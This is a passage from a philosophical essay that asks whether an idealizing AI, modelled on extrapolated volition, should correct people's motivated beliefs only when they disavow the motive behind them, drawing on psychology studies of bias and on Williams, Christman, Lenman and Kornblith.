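On the standard view, people want to be objective and believe that they are. They see bias in others and miss it in themselves, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. A second group saw a smaller gap of the same kind between themselves and their classmates, which suggests that the first result doesn't only reflect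 a low opinion of the average American.

A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, covered a wider range of biases. The travellers thought they were less prone than other travellers to biases that reflect badly on a person or that people seldom notice in themselves. They did not think this about biases that look harmless or that people eventually notice. These included some generous biases, such as thinking too highly of one's friends or trusting strangers too much. Most of the unflattering biases were also hard to notice, so the survey could not fully separate the two explanations.

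Another study comes closer to what an idealizer does, because participants learned about a bias just after showing it. Of 91 students who compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how objective measures would rate them. Only 24% expected a less flattering result, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the students in the last two groups were no doubt right, but hardly all of them.

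Pronin and colleagues also gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and randomly assigned one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. Participants in these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57). When a second question described the bias as a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

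The participants in these studies denied or played down a bias, but the researchers did not ask whether they would have approved of it. On the standard view, people deny their biases because they disapprove of them, and would correct them if they noticed. If so, people would disavow the motive almost every time an idealizer made it plain to them. The blind spot is consistent with this assumption but does not establish it, since people can also overlook an influence they would be happy to have.

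### Believing without evidence

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) tested the assumption in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. They call a belief biased if considerations unrelated to its accuracy, such as the benefits of holding it, helped to form it. They focused on moral considerations because they expected people to be most aware of those, so their results do not show how people regard their biases in general. All participants were US adults recruited online.

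In Studies 1a and 1b, 122 and 225 people, respectively, considered claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified foods are safe to eat. They said whether they believed each claim, how justified they felt, and where their evidence pointed. To judge the evidence in Study 1a, participants imagined telling a perfectly open-minded and rational listener everything they could say for and against the claim, then estimated how probable the listener would think it was. Some people may feel they have evidence they cannot pass on, so participants in Study 1b could also count personal experience. Participants also rated the moral benefits of holding the belief (being more useful to society and being a better friend and family member) and the practical benefits (having an easier life and being better liked).

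People mostly followed the evidence as they saw it, believing 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favoured and 17% of the others. But for the fifth of beliefs they rated most morally valuable, they held the belief in 43% of the trials in which they thought their evidence did not favour it. They still felt fairly justified in those trials, with an average rating of 4.92 on a scale from 1 to 7. Common examples were the beliefs that people have free will and that animals suffer as humans do. Practical benefit did not have this effect independently of moral value. It seemed to at first in Study 1b, but people often saw both kinds of benefit in the same beliefs, and the effect disappeared once the researchers took moral value into account.

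These answers are some evidence against the principle that anyone who attends to one of her beliefs must think she has adequate evidence for it. However, the 43% includes trials in which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced. Believing in free will on balanced evidence is closer to the cases William James defended than to the mother's case. The figure also comes from an exploratory analysis, and people may credit a belief with moral benefits because they already hold it. When participants in Study 1b divided up the reasons for their beliefs, they assigned an average of 59% to evidence and only 16% to moral benefits.

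### Admitting an influence

People can be wrong about why they believe something, so Cusimano and Lombrozo next tried to produce a moral bias and see whether people noticed it. In Study 2, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies from the 1990s on tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies used similar methods, but one team reported that white customers tipped more than non-white customers, while the other found no demographic differences. Some participants learned the result, and others learned only the methods and the research question.

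People who learned that the first team had found a racial difference rated the quality of its study at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among people who knew only its methods and goals. Knowing the result made almost no difference to ratings of the other study. Prior knowledge does not easily explain the lower rating. Similar people in a pilot survey had guessed, without much confidence, that Black customers tipped less, so the unwelcome result should not have surprised participants.

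The participants then rated how disrespectful it was to use race in forming beliefs about someone's tipping, and how much this opinion had influenced their view of the study. People who had read that there was a racial difference reported the most influence, at 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among those who knew only the study's methods and goals and 3.40 among those who had read that there was no difference. The groups did not differ in how much influence they reported from a similar opinion about using a person's sex to form beliefs, so they did not seem to be claiming just any respectable motive that came to mind. Participants also said whether their opinion about race had influenced them too much, not enough or the right amount. Across all conditions, 74% chose the right amount.

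Only one of the four groups showed a moral bias, so many of the people who approved had little bias to judge, and the 74% does not measure how many people endorsed a bias. For example, it would include a woman who said that respect had not influenced her at all and that this was the right amount, though she may well think that respect should have no influence. Approval did not differ detectably between the groups, even though one of them admitted to more influence, and this supports the authors' reading. But people in the groups without a detectable bias also reported a moderate influence, and some of them may have done so because the question suggested one.

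In Study 3, 700 people said whether they accepted the finding they had read about. Of those who read that Black and white customers tipped the same, 70% accepted it, compared with 53% of those who read that they tipped differently. Participants then rated how much respect and wishful thinking had affected them and the other participants. They generally attributed more bias to others, as the standard view predicts. For respect, the gap disappeared only among people who had read about a racial difference and did not accept it. This group, the most likely to have resisted evidence for a moral reason, rated their own bias and other people's almost equally, at about 4.5 out of 7. People who accepted the difference rated others at 4.70 and themselves at 3.60.

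Overall, 60% of participants in Study 3 said that respect had affected them to the right extent. Not all of the other 40% disavowed its influence, since that group includes anyone who said respect had affected them less than it should have. An idealizer that took that answer literally would have to give respect more weight.

In Study 4, Cusimano and Lombrozo asked about puberty-suppressing drugs for adolescents with gender dysphoria, a subject on which people have opposing moral concerns. They first asked 800 people how much they worried about concluding that such care helps when some teenagers might regret it, and about ruling out that it helps when some teenagers might need it and never get it. Each participant then read one of two findings from a real Dutch study of 70 adolescents, either that psychological functioning had improved after about two years on the drugs or that gender dysphoria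 had not. The Dutch study had no control group, so neither finding settles whether the treatment works.

Participants who worried more about wrongly concluding that the care helps were less likely to accept the finding of improvement and more likely to accept the finding that dysphoria had not changed. Those with the opposite worry showed the opposite pattern. Both effects remained after the researchers accounted for what participants had guessed beforehand. Participants also tended to name the concern that matched their conclusion as an influence on it. Most said they had given each concern the right weight (76% for one and 78% for the other). Participants who were satisfied with their reasoning still showed both the bias and the awareness of it, which partly answers the objection that the satisfied participants were the unbiased ones.

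### What others ought to believe

People may also reveal their standards when they judge someone else, which doesn't require them to detect their own biases. In the first study of their earlier paper, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave each of 839 people one of six stories. In one, which resembles the mother's case, campus police find cocaine in John's room, and John asks his childhood friend Adam to believe that it isn't his. Adam then hears that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers. Participants estimated what an advanced AI would conclude from all the information in Adam's mind, and then said what Adam ought to believe. On average, they thought the AI would give John a 39% chance of being innocent and that Adam should give him a 44% chance.

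The difference was larger for a newly married man who learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants thought the AI would give the marriage a 49% chance of lasting, but that the husband should give it a 68% chance. Across the six stories, 53% of participants recommended more optimism than they thought accurate, and 17% recommended a belief outside the range they had called consistent with the evidence. In John's story, only 9% did so. Many people would therefore want Adam to give his friend the benefit of the doubt, but few would want him to go beyond the evidence. The mother faces overwhelming evidence, so they might give her little support.

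The reason for the optimism also mattered. In a story from a second study, which had 1,021 participants, Adam tells everything he knows to Jasmine, who is no longer close to John. She owes John nothing, but the thought of anyone getting involved in drugs upsets her, so she would prefer to believe that he is innocent. Across four such stories, participants rated an optimistic belief as more justified and permissible when it came from an obligation (5.02 out of 7) than when it came from a preference (4.34), though they did not condemn the preference-based belief outright. When both characters followed the evidence instead, participants gave the one with the obligation the lower rating.

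Participants may have assumed that a close friend or a husband has evidence that others lack. To address this, Cusimano and Lombrozo's third study kept only the 142 of 233 people who thought the husband and a friend of his had nearly the same evidence. These participants thought the evidence made divorce more likely than not. Even so, they rated the husband as more justified in believing he had no chance of divorce (5.24) than in believing he had a 70% chance (4.05).

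Armor, Massey and Sackett reported in 2008 that people who prescribe unrealistic optimism to others often prescribe more of it than they expect others to have. Cusimano and Lombrozo partly replicated this. In three of their six stories, including the husband's, participants thought that the main character should be more optimistic than he or she probably would be. Cusimano and Lombrozo also describe a 2015 finding by Tenney, Logg and Moore that people recommended too much optimism to someone who had made a decision and needed the motivation to carry it out, but not to someone still deciding.

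Timing matters because an idealizer is usually meant to work out what a person would decide, such as whether the woman with the lump would see a doctor. People who would welcome her hope during treatment might still want her to make that decision without it. These older findings are only suggestive, though, because the researchers did not control what evidence the characters had, and someone who has already decided may have better grounds for optimism.

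### When people correct themselves

An economics experiment comes closer to the structure of the endorsement criterion, although it concerns choices rather than beliefs. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them an incentive to report this. These axioms are general rules of consistency, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and their choices sometimes broke rules they had accepted. When the researchers let them reconsider these choices, many revised them to fit the rules. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck had written that a majority did so, and concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes.

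*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the subjects could also have kept their choices and withdrawn their support for the rule. The revisions are more informative because people who dislike inconsistency had two ways to remove it. The paper also describes a rival interpretation, that people break the axioms intentionally and think it rational to do so. This does not fit the subjects who changed their choices well, but it might fit others.

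The lottery subjects often abandoned their choices, whereas most of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants approved of how they had reasoned. This may be because the lottery subjects had first committed to a rule and probably cared little about the particular choices that broke it. The participants who read about tipping had not committed to impartiality beforehand, and they cared about respect.

Many of them might have accepted such a rule if someone had asked. In a survey that Cusimano and Lombrozo cite, 78% of participants agreed with statements such as that being able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence was important to them. One could combine the two designs by asking people whether they accept the rule, showing them that they had judged an unwelcome study more harshly, and letting them change either the judgment or the rule. Some would probably revise their judgment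 of the study, and others would make an exception to the rule for beliefs about race. Only the first group would have disavowed the influence of respect. An idealizer might therefore get more disavowals by starting from a person's general principles than from the case at hand.

### Which beliefs the idealizer would correct

An idealizer needs to know whether a particular person would endorse a particular motive, and these experiments do not show that. The researchers detected bias by comparing groups, so they could not tell whether any one participant's belief was motivated. Participants also gave their current views in a short survey, while the criterion relies on what they would say on reflection, perhaps with much fuller knowledge. Still, as a rough guide, the results suggest that the criterion would tend to allow correction of self-serving beliefs and protect morally motivated ones.

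A student who gets a low score on the social intelligence test might decide, partly out of hurt pride, that the test is worthless. At first she would probably deny that her score influenced her opinion. If the idealizer convinced her that it had, she would have little reason to defend the influence, since people do not seem to treat the practical benefits of a belief as a justification for holding it. She might then disavow the motive, which would allow the idealizer to correct her opinion of the test, or she might not care, like the shopkeeper, and her opinion would stay.

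Someone who doubts the tipping study out of respect for Black customers is more likely to say that her respect influenced her the right amount. If she says this and the study is correct, the idealizer would have to leave her mistaken belief in place. It would treat her differently from the student, although both judged evidence by how welcome the result was.

The criterion could also preserve disagreements about facts. Suppose two parents resemble the participants in Study 4. One fears teenagers will regret treatment and believes puberty blockers don't help, while the other fears teenagers will go without treatment and believes the drugs do help. Each knows this fear has affected their belief and thinks it should. Cusimano and Lombrozo argue that pointing out the source of such a disagreement won't resolve it, because both sides already know the source. If the idealizer treated both answers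 as endorsements, it would rely on conflicting beliefs about the same drugs when working out what each parent wants.

But the parents may be endorsing only a demand for stronger evidence before they accept a claim that could hurt teenagers if it were false. That demand is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it gives neither parent a reason to keep a false belief once the truth is available. A parent who says the fear had the right amount of influence may mean only that caution was appropriate given what anyone knew at the time.

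## What the person must know before giving a verdict

The survey participants answered with whatever they happened to know. The endorsement criterion relies instead on what people would say on reflection, so someone has to decide what the reflecting person knows. At a minimum, that person needs to know that the motive is influencing their belief. The mother can't say whether she wants her love to influence her view of the theft if she is sure it doesn't. She would reply that she has looked at the evidence, mention careless police laboratories, and treat the question as one about other mothers. The idealizer has to tell her why she believes what she does before she can give a verdict.

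### The first correction

Telling the mother that her confidence in her son comes from love corrects a factual belief, because she mistakenly thinks the evidence accounts for it. Her mistake is probably motivated too. People tend to miss their own biases, and she has a particular reason to miss this one, because her confidence would comfort her less if she knew it came from love.

If the criterion applied to her mistake about her own mind, the idealizer could never start. Before correcting the mistake, it would need her to disavow the motive that hides her love's influence from her. She can't disavow a motive she doesn't know about, and the idealizer would also need permission to tell her about it. The criterion therefore needs an exemption that lets the idealizer correct people's beliefs about why they believe things, whether or not they endorse the motives behind those beliefs.

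This exemption is easy to defend in the mother's case. If she approves of her reasoning because she thinks it was impartial, she has approved of something that did not happen, and the idealizer has learned nothing about her attitude to her love. But some people would rather not know why they believe what they do. A widower who believes his marriage was happy may suspect that he has needed to believe this, and may have decided long ago not to look into it. The criterion should respect this decision because it is a considered attitude to his own motives, but the exemption overrides it.

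The idealizer also has to choose how much to disclose. Arbital's campaigner against green shoes sees a printout of all his emotions. The mother could learn only that love affects her belief, or she could watch how love brings up a memory of her son nursing an injured bird in place of a memory of money missing from her purse. She might be untroubled by the bare statement but shaken by the details.

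### Calling a belief motivated

Before disclosing anything, the idealizer must establish that the belief is motivated. This is a claim about what caused the belief, so in principle someone could establish it without deciding whether the belief is justified. But observers usually notice first that a belief is stronger than the evidence supports, and then look for a motive to explain why. To notice this, they need their own view of the evidence.

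Nearly everyone except the mother agrees about the evidence against her son. It is harder to judge the beliefs of the two parents who disagree about puberty blockers. Each could sincerely say that her own belief comes from evidence and the other's from fear. To call either belief motivated on these grounds, an idealizer would need its own reading of an unsettled medical question. It would also need a standard for how much evidence is enough, and setting that standard is partly a question of value.

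Watching what people do won't settle the diagnosis either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that observers cannot work out both what an agent wants and how rational the agent is from behaviour alone, unless they make normative assumptions. When the mother pays the lawyer, she may have misread the evidence and want justice for a son she believes is innocent, or she may have read it correctly and want him free whatever he did.

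Yudkowsky's idealizer can look inside people's minds, so it could test for the motive directly. It could give a model of the mother the same case file with another woman's son in it. But this would remove both her love and her twenty years of acquaintance with her son, some of which is evidence about him. To isolate the effect of her love, the idealizer would have to remove her feeling for him but keep her knowledge of him, and decide which of her impressions count as knowledge.

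The diagnosis therefore has to take a position on the evidence, even if it can stay neutral about whether love is a good thing. This is a modest problem for the criterion, since an idealizer already needs views about the facts to correct false beliefs. It becomes serious when people's values affect how much evidence they require, as with the two parents.

### When asking removes the belief

If the diagnosis is right and the idealizer tells the mother that her love influences her belief in her son's innocence, she may immediately stop believing it.

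The mother has learned that she is an unreliable judge of whether her son committed the theft, which is a good reason to be less confident in her reading of the file. A man who discovers that he is wearing tinted glasses should likewise become less sure about the colour of a wall, although the wall may be exactly the colour he thought. But she would commit the genetic fallacy if she concluded that her belief is false merely because of how she came to hold it, since whether her son committed the theft does not depend on her psychology. By contrast, *vindicating reasons*, a philosophical paper, describes a community that believes it is entitled to its land. Historical research can bear on this belief because its truth depends on what happened in the past.

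The idealizer may have removed the belief by trying to find out whether it was allowed to. This matters most if the mother would have endorsed her love's influence. She hears the explanation, loses her faith in her son, and then says truthfully that she would rather have kept it. Under the criterion, her belief should have stayed. Other mothers would keep the belief, either because they found new arguments for it or because, like the nervous airline passenger, they could not stop believing what they had reasoned against.

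A defender of the criterion can reply that nobody needs to tell the real mother anything. The idealizer can disclose the motive to a model of her and record the verdict. This spares the mother distress, but if the idealizer then works out what the informed model would want, it is extrapolating from a mother who has already lost her faith. To avoid this, the idealizer needs two models. It tells one about the motive and asks for a verdict. It extrapolates from the other, which it doesn't tell about the motive, and uses the verdict only to decide whether to correct that model's belief about the theft.

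Using two models separates the question from the correction, but it fits badly with the rest of extrapolated volition, which, as Arbital describes it, also improves people's understanding of themselves. If the mother endorses her love's influence, the idealizer has to leave knowledge of her own motives out of the second model to be sure that the belief survives, and it would then work out what she would want if she knew more about everything except herself.

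The separation may also fail once the idealizer acts. Suppose that, in the first model, the mother disavows the influence, and the lawyer concludes that she would not spend the savings on this defence if she were better informed. If he acts on that conclusion, she will ask why he isn't following her instructions. He must then either answer honestly, which discloses the motive to the real woman after all, or avoid the question and manage her affairs for a reason she has never heard.

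### The critical theory test

Political philosophers have used a similar test, from critical theory, on beliefs that whole groups hold. Critical theory is a tradition of social philosophy that began with the Frankfurt School in Germany. Understanding Society's *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) explains that critical theorists object to people's false beliefs about their own society partly because people who hold them achieve neither enlightenment nor emancipation.

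According to *ideal speech*, a review in the London Review of Books, Raymond Geuss's 1981 book *The Idea of a Critical Theory* distinguishes three ways to free people from an illusion. A critic can show them that their beliefs do not match the world, have origins they would not accept on reflection, or have consequences they would disavow. The reviewer finds only the first straightforward. Geuss also argued that the Freudian claim that illusions come from wish-fulfilment looks like a criticism of origins but is not one. The idealizer's objection may also only look like one about origins. If the mother says that she doesn't want her love to affect her belief, she may object only to being wrong, not to the love's role as such.

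Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, made the test explicit by asking whether a group would give up a belief "if they were to understand properly how they came to hold" it. He was thinking of disadvantaged people whom more powerful people had taught to accept their society as just. He did not think power discredits every belief it helps to produce. For example, children learn geography in schools they have to attend, and most of what they learn there passes the test.

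Williams describes how the disadvantaged group might reason.

1. They believe that the distribution of power and advantages in their society is basically just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful party, whom he calls the instructors, trained them to.
3. They see that the instructors' authority comes from the system itself, so the instructors are in a sound position to call the system just only if it is just.
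4. They see that there are good explanations of why the instructors believe in their own authority, and that these explanations would hold even if the system were unjust.

The group then has no reason to accept what the instructors say about justice. It would have reason to trust a mathematics teacher, because there is no obvious motive for teaching false mathematics, and the lessons themselves suggest ways to check the results.

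The mother could reason in much the same way. She learns that she believes in her son's innocence only because she loves him, and she sees that she would have reached the same conclusion if he were guilty, so she has no reason left to believe it. If she followed this reasoning, she would give up the belief, which means it fails Williams's critical theory test. It fails whether she is ashamed or proud of her love's influence, because the test depends on whether she would keep the belief, not on whether she approves of its cause. The endorsement criterion gives different results for the ashamed mother and the proud one, and so protects some beliefs that Williams's test would not.

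This difference is easier to accept in a family than in an unjust society. Williams's argument depends on the instructors having power over the people they teach and benefiting from what those people believe. The mother's belief comes from her own love, and no one else has to have planned it or gained from it. She can therefore approve of its cause without approving of anyone's power over her.

Williams contributes most to the reflection condition by explaining the phrase "if they were to understand". He saw that almost any belief would pass if people judged it only by their current beliefs. If they judged it from an entirely external point of view, the critic's own opinions would largely determine the verdict. He proposed that people start from their current beliefs and subject them to criticism. The idealizer could show the mother that she read two similar files differently, let her look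 for some other explanation, and go on only when she agreed that there was none. It should not simply announce that love has distorted her judgment.

Williams admitted that his account of this reasoning was artificial, and that the reasoning is often started by an outside influence. He also allowed that reasonable people can doubt whether any society could survive if its members fully understood what they were doing. A similar doubt about families would partly support the widower.

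### Christman's test

The philosopher John Christman developed a test for whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, which means roughly that the desire is the person's own. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the original 1991 version, which has three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, their lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

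The ban on self-deception is hard to apply to the mother. Her love biases her reading of the file, and it may also bias her opinion of that love by leading her to look for reasons to approve of it. To free her reflection of self-deception, an idealizer would have to remove this second bias. But if it removed too much, the verdict would come from a woman who no longer loved her son in the same way, and her approval would prove as little as the horror of a Fred who has lost his hatred.

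Christman raised two further problems in the endnotes of *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele. First, irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have said in an imagined situation. The mother might say one thing on her son's birthday and another on a day when he had lied to her. Second, people can feel differently about a trait than about how they acquired it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates how a crotchety old teacher taught them. The mother might likewise value her faith in her son but dislike the selective remembering that sustains it. In the same notes, Christman extended his test beyond desires to values, character traits and "many other cognitive and psychological states", which brings it closer to beliefs.

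His 2009 version, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes in full, partly addresses the problem of accidents. The person now reflects at length and "over a variety of conditions", knowing an adequate description of how the characteristic developed. They count as autonomous if they would not be alienated from it, where being alienated means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life. An idealizer that borrowed this idea would ask the mother on many imagined days and give little weight to an answer that depended on the day.

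Christman's test is also easier to pass than Frankfurt's, since people don't have to identify with a characteristic as long as they don't repudiate it. Quante objects that Christman does not make clear how strong the repudiation must be. If any reservation counts as alienation, the test is as demanding as Frankfurt's. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes few people besides those with no settled sense of themselves. Disavowal has the same ambiguity. Many people would wince if they saw how a motive had shaped their beliefs, so the idealizer may correct most motivated beliefs if wincing counts as disavowal, but very few if disavowal requires horror like Fred's.

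The shopkeeper who has no view about his pride is not alienated from it, so under Christman's test the pride would count as his own, and he would get more protection than he seems to deserve. Quante would keep the idea of identification but treat people as autonomous by default, until someone raises a specific challenge. If we applied this to beliefs, the shopkeeper's forecast would stand until someone pointed to a problem with it, and the shop's accounts might be enough to show one.

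### Present, informed and later selves

Neither of the older tests specifies which version of the person gives the verdict. The idealizer could consult the mother as she is now, with one added fact about her motive. It could also consult a version of her who knows all the relevant facts, or the woman she will be in twenty years.

The criterion concerns whether the mother wants her love to influence what she believes when she can't be sure of the truth. Full information would undermine this test, even though extrapolated volition is about what people would want if they knew more, because she would know whether her son committed the theft. If he did, she has already lost the belief that the idealizer is asking permission to correct, and she will judge her love's influence by its results. Her verdict would reflect what she thinks of having been wrong; for example, she might resent that influence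 because it nearly cost the family its savings.

The idealizer can avoid this by withholding the disputed fact and supplying the general ones. The mother should know how often parents in her position are mistaken, what would happen if the defence failed, and how a plea bargain works. The woman with the lump should know how often lumps turn out to be cancer and how much a delay matters, but not whether hers is cancer. Each can then judge whether to trust the motive in a case like hers. The line between general and particular facts isn't sharp, though. If the mother learns that nearly every parent who faces this kind of evidence has a guilty child, she can infer that her own child is almost certainly guilty.

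Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the verdict from a later self. They propose rules for AI systems whose users' preferences change over time, partly because of the systems. One rule, which they call reflective endorsement, permits a system's policy only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied the person would be with τ when looking back from T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. D is high if the person would prefer a version of τ with some readily available change.

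The result depends on T. The mother may stand by her decisions on the day of the verdict, regret them a year later when the money is gone, and be proud of them again in old age. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and say one could require endorsement over a period instead. The system might also satisfy the rule by turning the person into someone who is pleased with whatever it did. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline policy.

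Under another of their rules, a system must not act in ways expected to worsen factual errors that shape preferences, and it may help reduce them where reliable evidence exists. The rule covers factual error, not moral disagreement, and it applies whatever the person thinks of the motive behind the error. A system that followed it could treat the mother's belief about the theft like any other mistake. Kanwal and Tran use reflective endorsement to judge how things turn out for a person, but don't require it before a system corrects a factual error.

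Later selves are not always better judges. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, discusses Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who is committed to giving away the estate he will inherit, but fears he will be a middle-aged conservative by then. A test based on his final preferences would favour the conservative. Lenman contrasts him with a teenager who falls in with neo-Nazis and later sees that their ideology is hateful nonsense. Most people would trust the older self in the teenager's case but may well side with the younger self in the nobleman's, so age can't explain the difference.

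Lenman's ideal is a life that a person could accept from their own point of view at every time. He suggests the nobleman look for a life that both his selves would respect. An idealizer could follow this advice by correcting a motivated belief only if the present self, the better-informed self and the later self all disavow the motive. Fred's three selves would probably all disavow his hatred. But always requiring all three to agree would let the young neo-Nazi veto the judgment of his older self, who has abandoned those views. Lenman thinks the older man may dismiss his younger self as unreasonable. He accepts that this dismissal relies on the older man's present values but denies that it is circular, because people can only criticise one part of their outlook from the standpoint of the rest.

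That is a good answer for someone running his own life. It helps the idealizer less, because if the idealizer decides which of a person's selves is reasonable, it is using its own values to choose which self gives the verdict.

### Preferences about how to reflect

The idealizer might let the person choose the conditions for reflection. Franklin and colleagues argue that it must at least consider the person's wishes about them. Many theorists define someone's idealized preferences as those they would have after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these requirements "are themselves meta-preferences", or preferences about what one's preferences should be. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of their lives reveal their true preferences, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be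 more consistent than unemotional ones.

The mother might make this complaint about the whole procedure, saying that an hour of calm thought is the wrong time to judge a mother's love and that the idealizer should ask her while she is sitting across from her son in the visiting room. Insisting on calm would favor one view of how love and judgment should relate, and her verdict might depend on that choice.

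The argument applies to some parts of the reflection condition more than others. The mother can reasonably reject calm, solitude, or unlimited time. But whatever she prefers, she can't give a verdict on her love's influence without knowing about that influence, so this knowledge is a requirement rather than a preference about how to think. The requirement is modest and leaves out much of what makes a verdict "reflective". If she is to choose the rest, the idealizer has to decide what state she is in when she chooses, and different starting states could lead to different stable answers.

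Franklin and colleagues note in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The criterion has no such safeguard. Suppose the mother faintly wishes she were more objective but passionately wants to stand by her son. The faint wish is a disavowal, so under the criterion as stated, the idealizer could act on it.

### Unstable answers and biased predictions

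Even under well-chosen conditions, what someone says about a motive may not reflect a lasting attitude. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 volunteers a paper survey of moral opinions, covering both general principles and issues in the news. As the volunteers turned the pages, a hidden patch of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor people's e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain their ratings. 69% of the volunteers missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

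If people can sincerely defend a position because they think they hold it, the idealizer could create an endorsement by suggesting one. The mother may explain eloquently why love should guide her judgment if she is told that she has always believed in putting family first, and why it shouldn't if she is told that she has always prided herself on fairness. The experiment doesn't show that her attitudes would change this easily. Most people have thought more about their children than about government surveillance, and some volunteers may have noticed a reversal but not wanted to make a fuss.

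Arbital discusses a related problem, which is how to help someone whose pizza preferences are circular. One way is to work out what they would ask for if they knew about the circularity. But if the answer varied wildly with how it was explained to them, Arbital's fallback would be a simpler method, such as letting them choose their own toppings. An idealizer could check for disavowal in the same way, by describing the motive to the mother in several fair ways and accepting her verdict only if it stayed the same. If it changed with the description, she would have given no clear disavowal, and the criterion would leave her belief in place.

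Often, though, the idealizer won't be able to ask the person and will have to predict what they would say, just as Quante notes that an onlooker may have to supply the reflection in Christman's test. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a bias that could affect such predictions. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, they asked people which parts of someone's behaviour reflected that person's true self, or who they really are deep down. People were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good, and observers with different moral values saw it in different behaviour. In one story, a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to find his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

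These studies measured judgments about the true self, not predictions of what someone would say on reflection, and people might be more careful about a prediction they expected someone to check. But an idealizer could easily confuse the two. An idealizer that values impartiality may find it obvious that the mother would, deep down, disavow her love's influence, while one that values loyalty may find it just as obvious that she wouldn't. Readers who feel sure that the real Fred is the one without hatred may also be relying partly on their own opinion of hatred. Fred's existing attitudes are better evidence than that feeling. For a real person, the idealizer would need similar evidence, such as what the person has said about similar motives in the past and whether the idealizer's predictions about other people have matched those people's answers.

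## The regress of endorsement and attempts to stop it

Suppose an idealizer has this kind of evidence and correctly predicts that the mother would disavow her love's influence on her belief about the theft. Her disavowal is another of her attitudes, and it may also be motivated. If her love can count only when she endorses it, it is hard to see why her disavowal should count without her endorsement.

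A violinist believes, mostly out of envy, that a colleague got her seat in the orchestra through connections. On reflection, he wishes envy didn't influence what he thinks of her. But he wishes this mostly out of vanity, because he likes to see himself as generous. The idealizer could then ask whether he wants vanity to shape that wish, and his answer would have some motive too. This is the regress of endorsement, in which a person must endorse each endorsing attitude in turn, with no evident last level.

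### The argument in steps

For the endorsement criterion, the argument runs as follows.

1. A motive does not gain authority over what a person wants just because the person has it. Endorsement gives it that authority, and disavowal takes it away.
2. To endorse or disavow a motive is to have a further attitude, such as a wish or a judgment about the motive.
3. An attitude does not gain authority just by being about another attitude.
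4. The further attitude therefore has authority only if the person endorses it as well, which takes a third attitude.
5. The same reasoning applies to the third attitude and to every later one.
6. Nobody has an endless series of such attitudes, so no verdict on a motive ever has authority.

If the argument works, an idealizer that follows the criterion can never correct a motivated belief, because the criterion requires a disavowal that counts and there are none. Under the reversed rule, which protects a belief only if the person endorses its motive, the idealizer would correct every motivated belief. The person's own attitudes would make no difference under either rule.

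The argument depends mainly on its third step, which Watson defended in his 1975 essay "Free Agency" by asking whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. The violinist might feel envy and also wish to be free of it, yet not care which of the two prevails. Watson concluded that adding second-order desires to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If the violinist does side with his wish, something other than its being second-order must explain why it represents his own standpoint.

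Hilary Kornblith applied the same argument much more widely in his 2012 book *On Reflection*. He argued that philosophers had relied on reflection to explain knowledge, reasoning, free will and the authority of norms, and that each explanation fails in a similar way. Smithies sets out the version about knowledge in *Reflection On*, a commentary on the book. Laurence BonJour held that a belief is justified only if the person holds it on the basis of reflection. But reflecting produces a second-order belief, for example that one's evidence is good, and this belief can justify the first only if it is justified too, which by BonJour's standard takes more reflection. Kornblith concludes that "no amount of reflective scrutiny is enough", because wherever a person stops, they are relying on some belief they have not scrutinized.

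Kornblith also objected on empirical grounds that reflection is often no more reliable than the thinking it is meant to check. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes one of the studies behind this objection. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported that people judging a row of stockings chose the ones at the right-hand end four times as often as the ones at the left. Asked for their reasons, the participants cited the knit, the weave and the workmanship. Reflecting on a judgment can therefore produce only a justification for it, much as Kunda's student produces a theory about why she will do well. The violinist's verdict on his envy comes from the same mind as the envy, and the idealizer has no reason to assume that his second-order thinking is more impartial than his first-order thinking.

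### When the endorsement depends on a false belief

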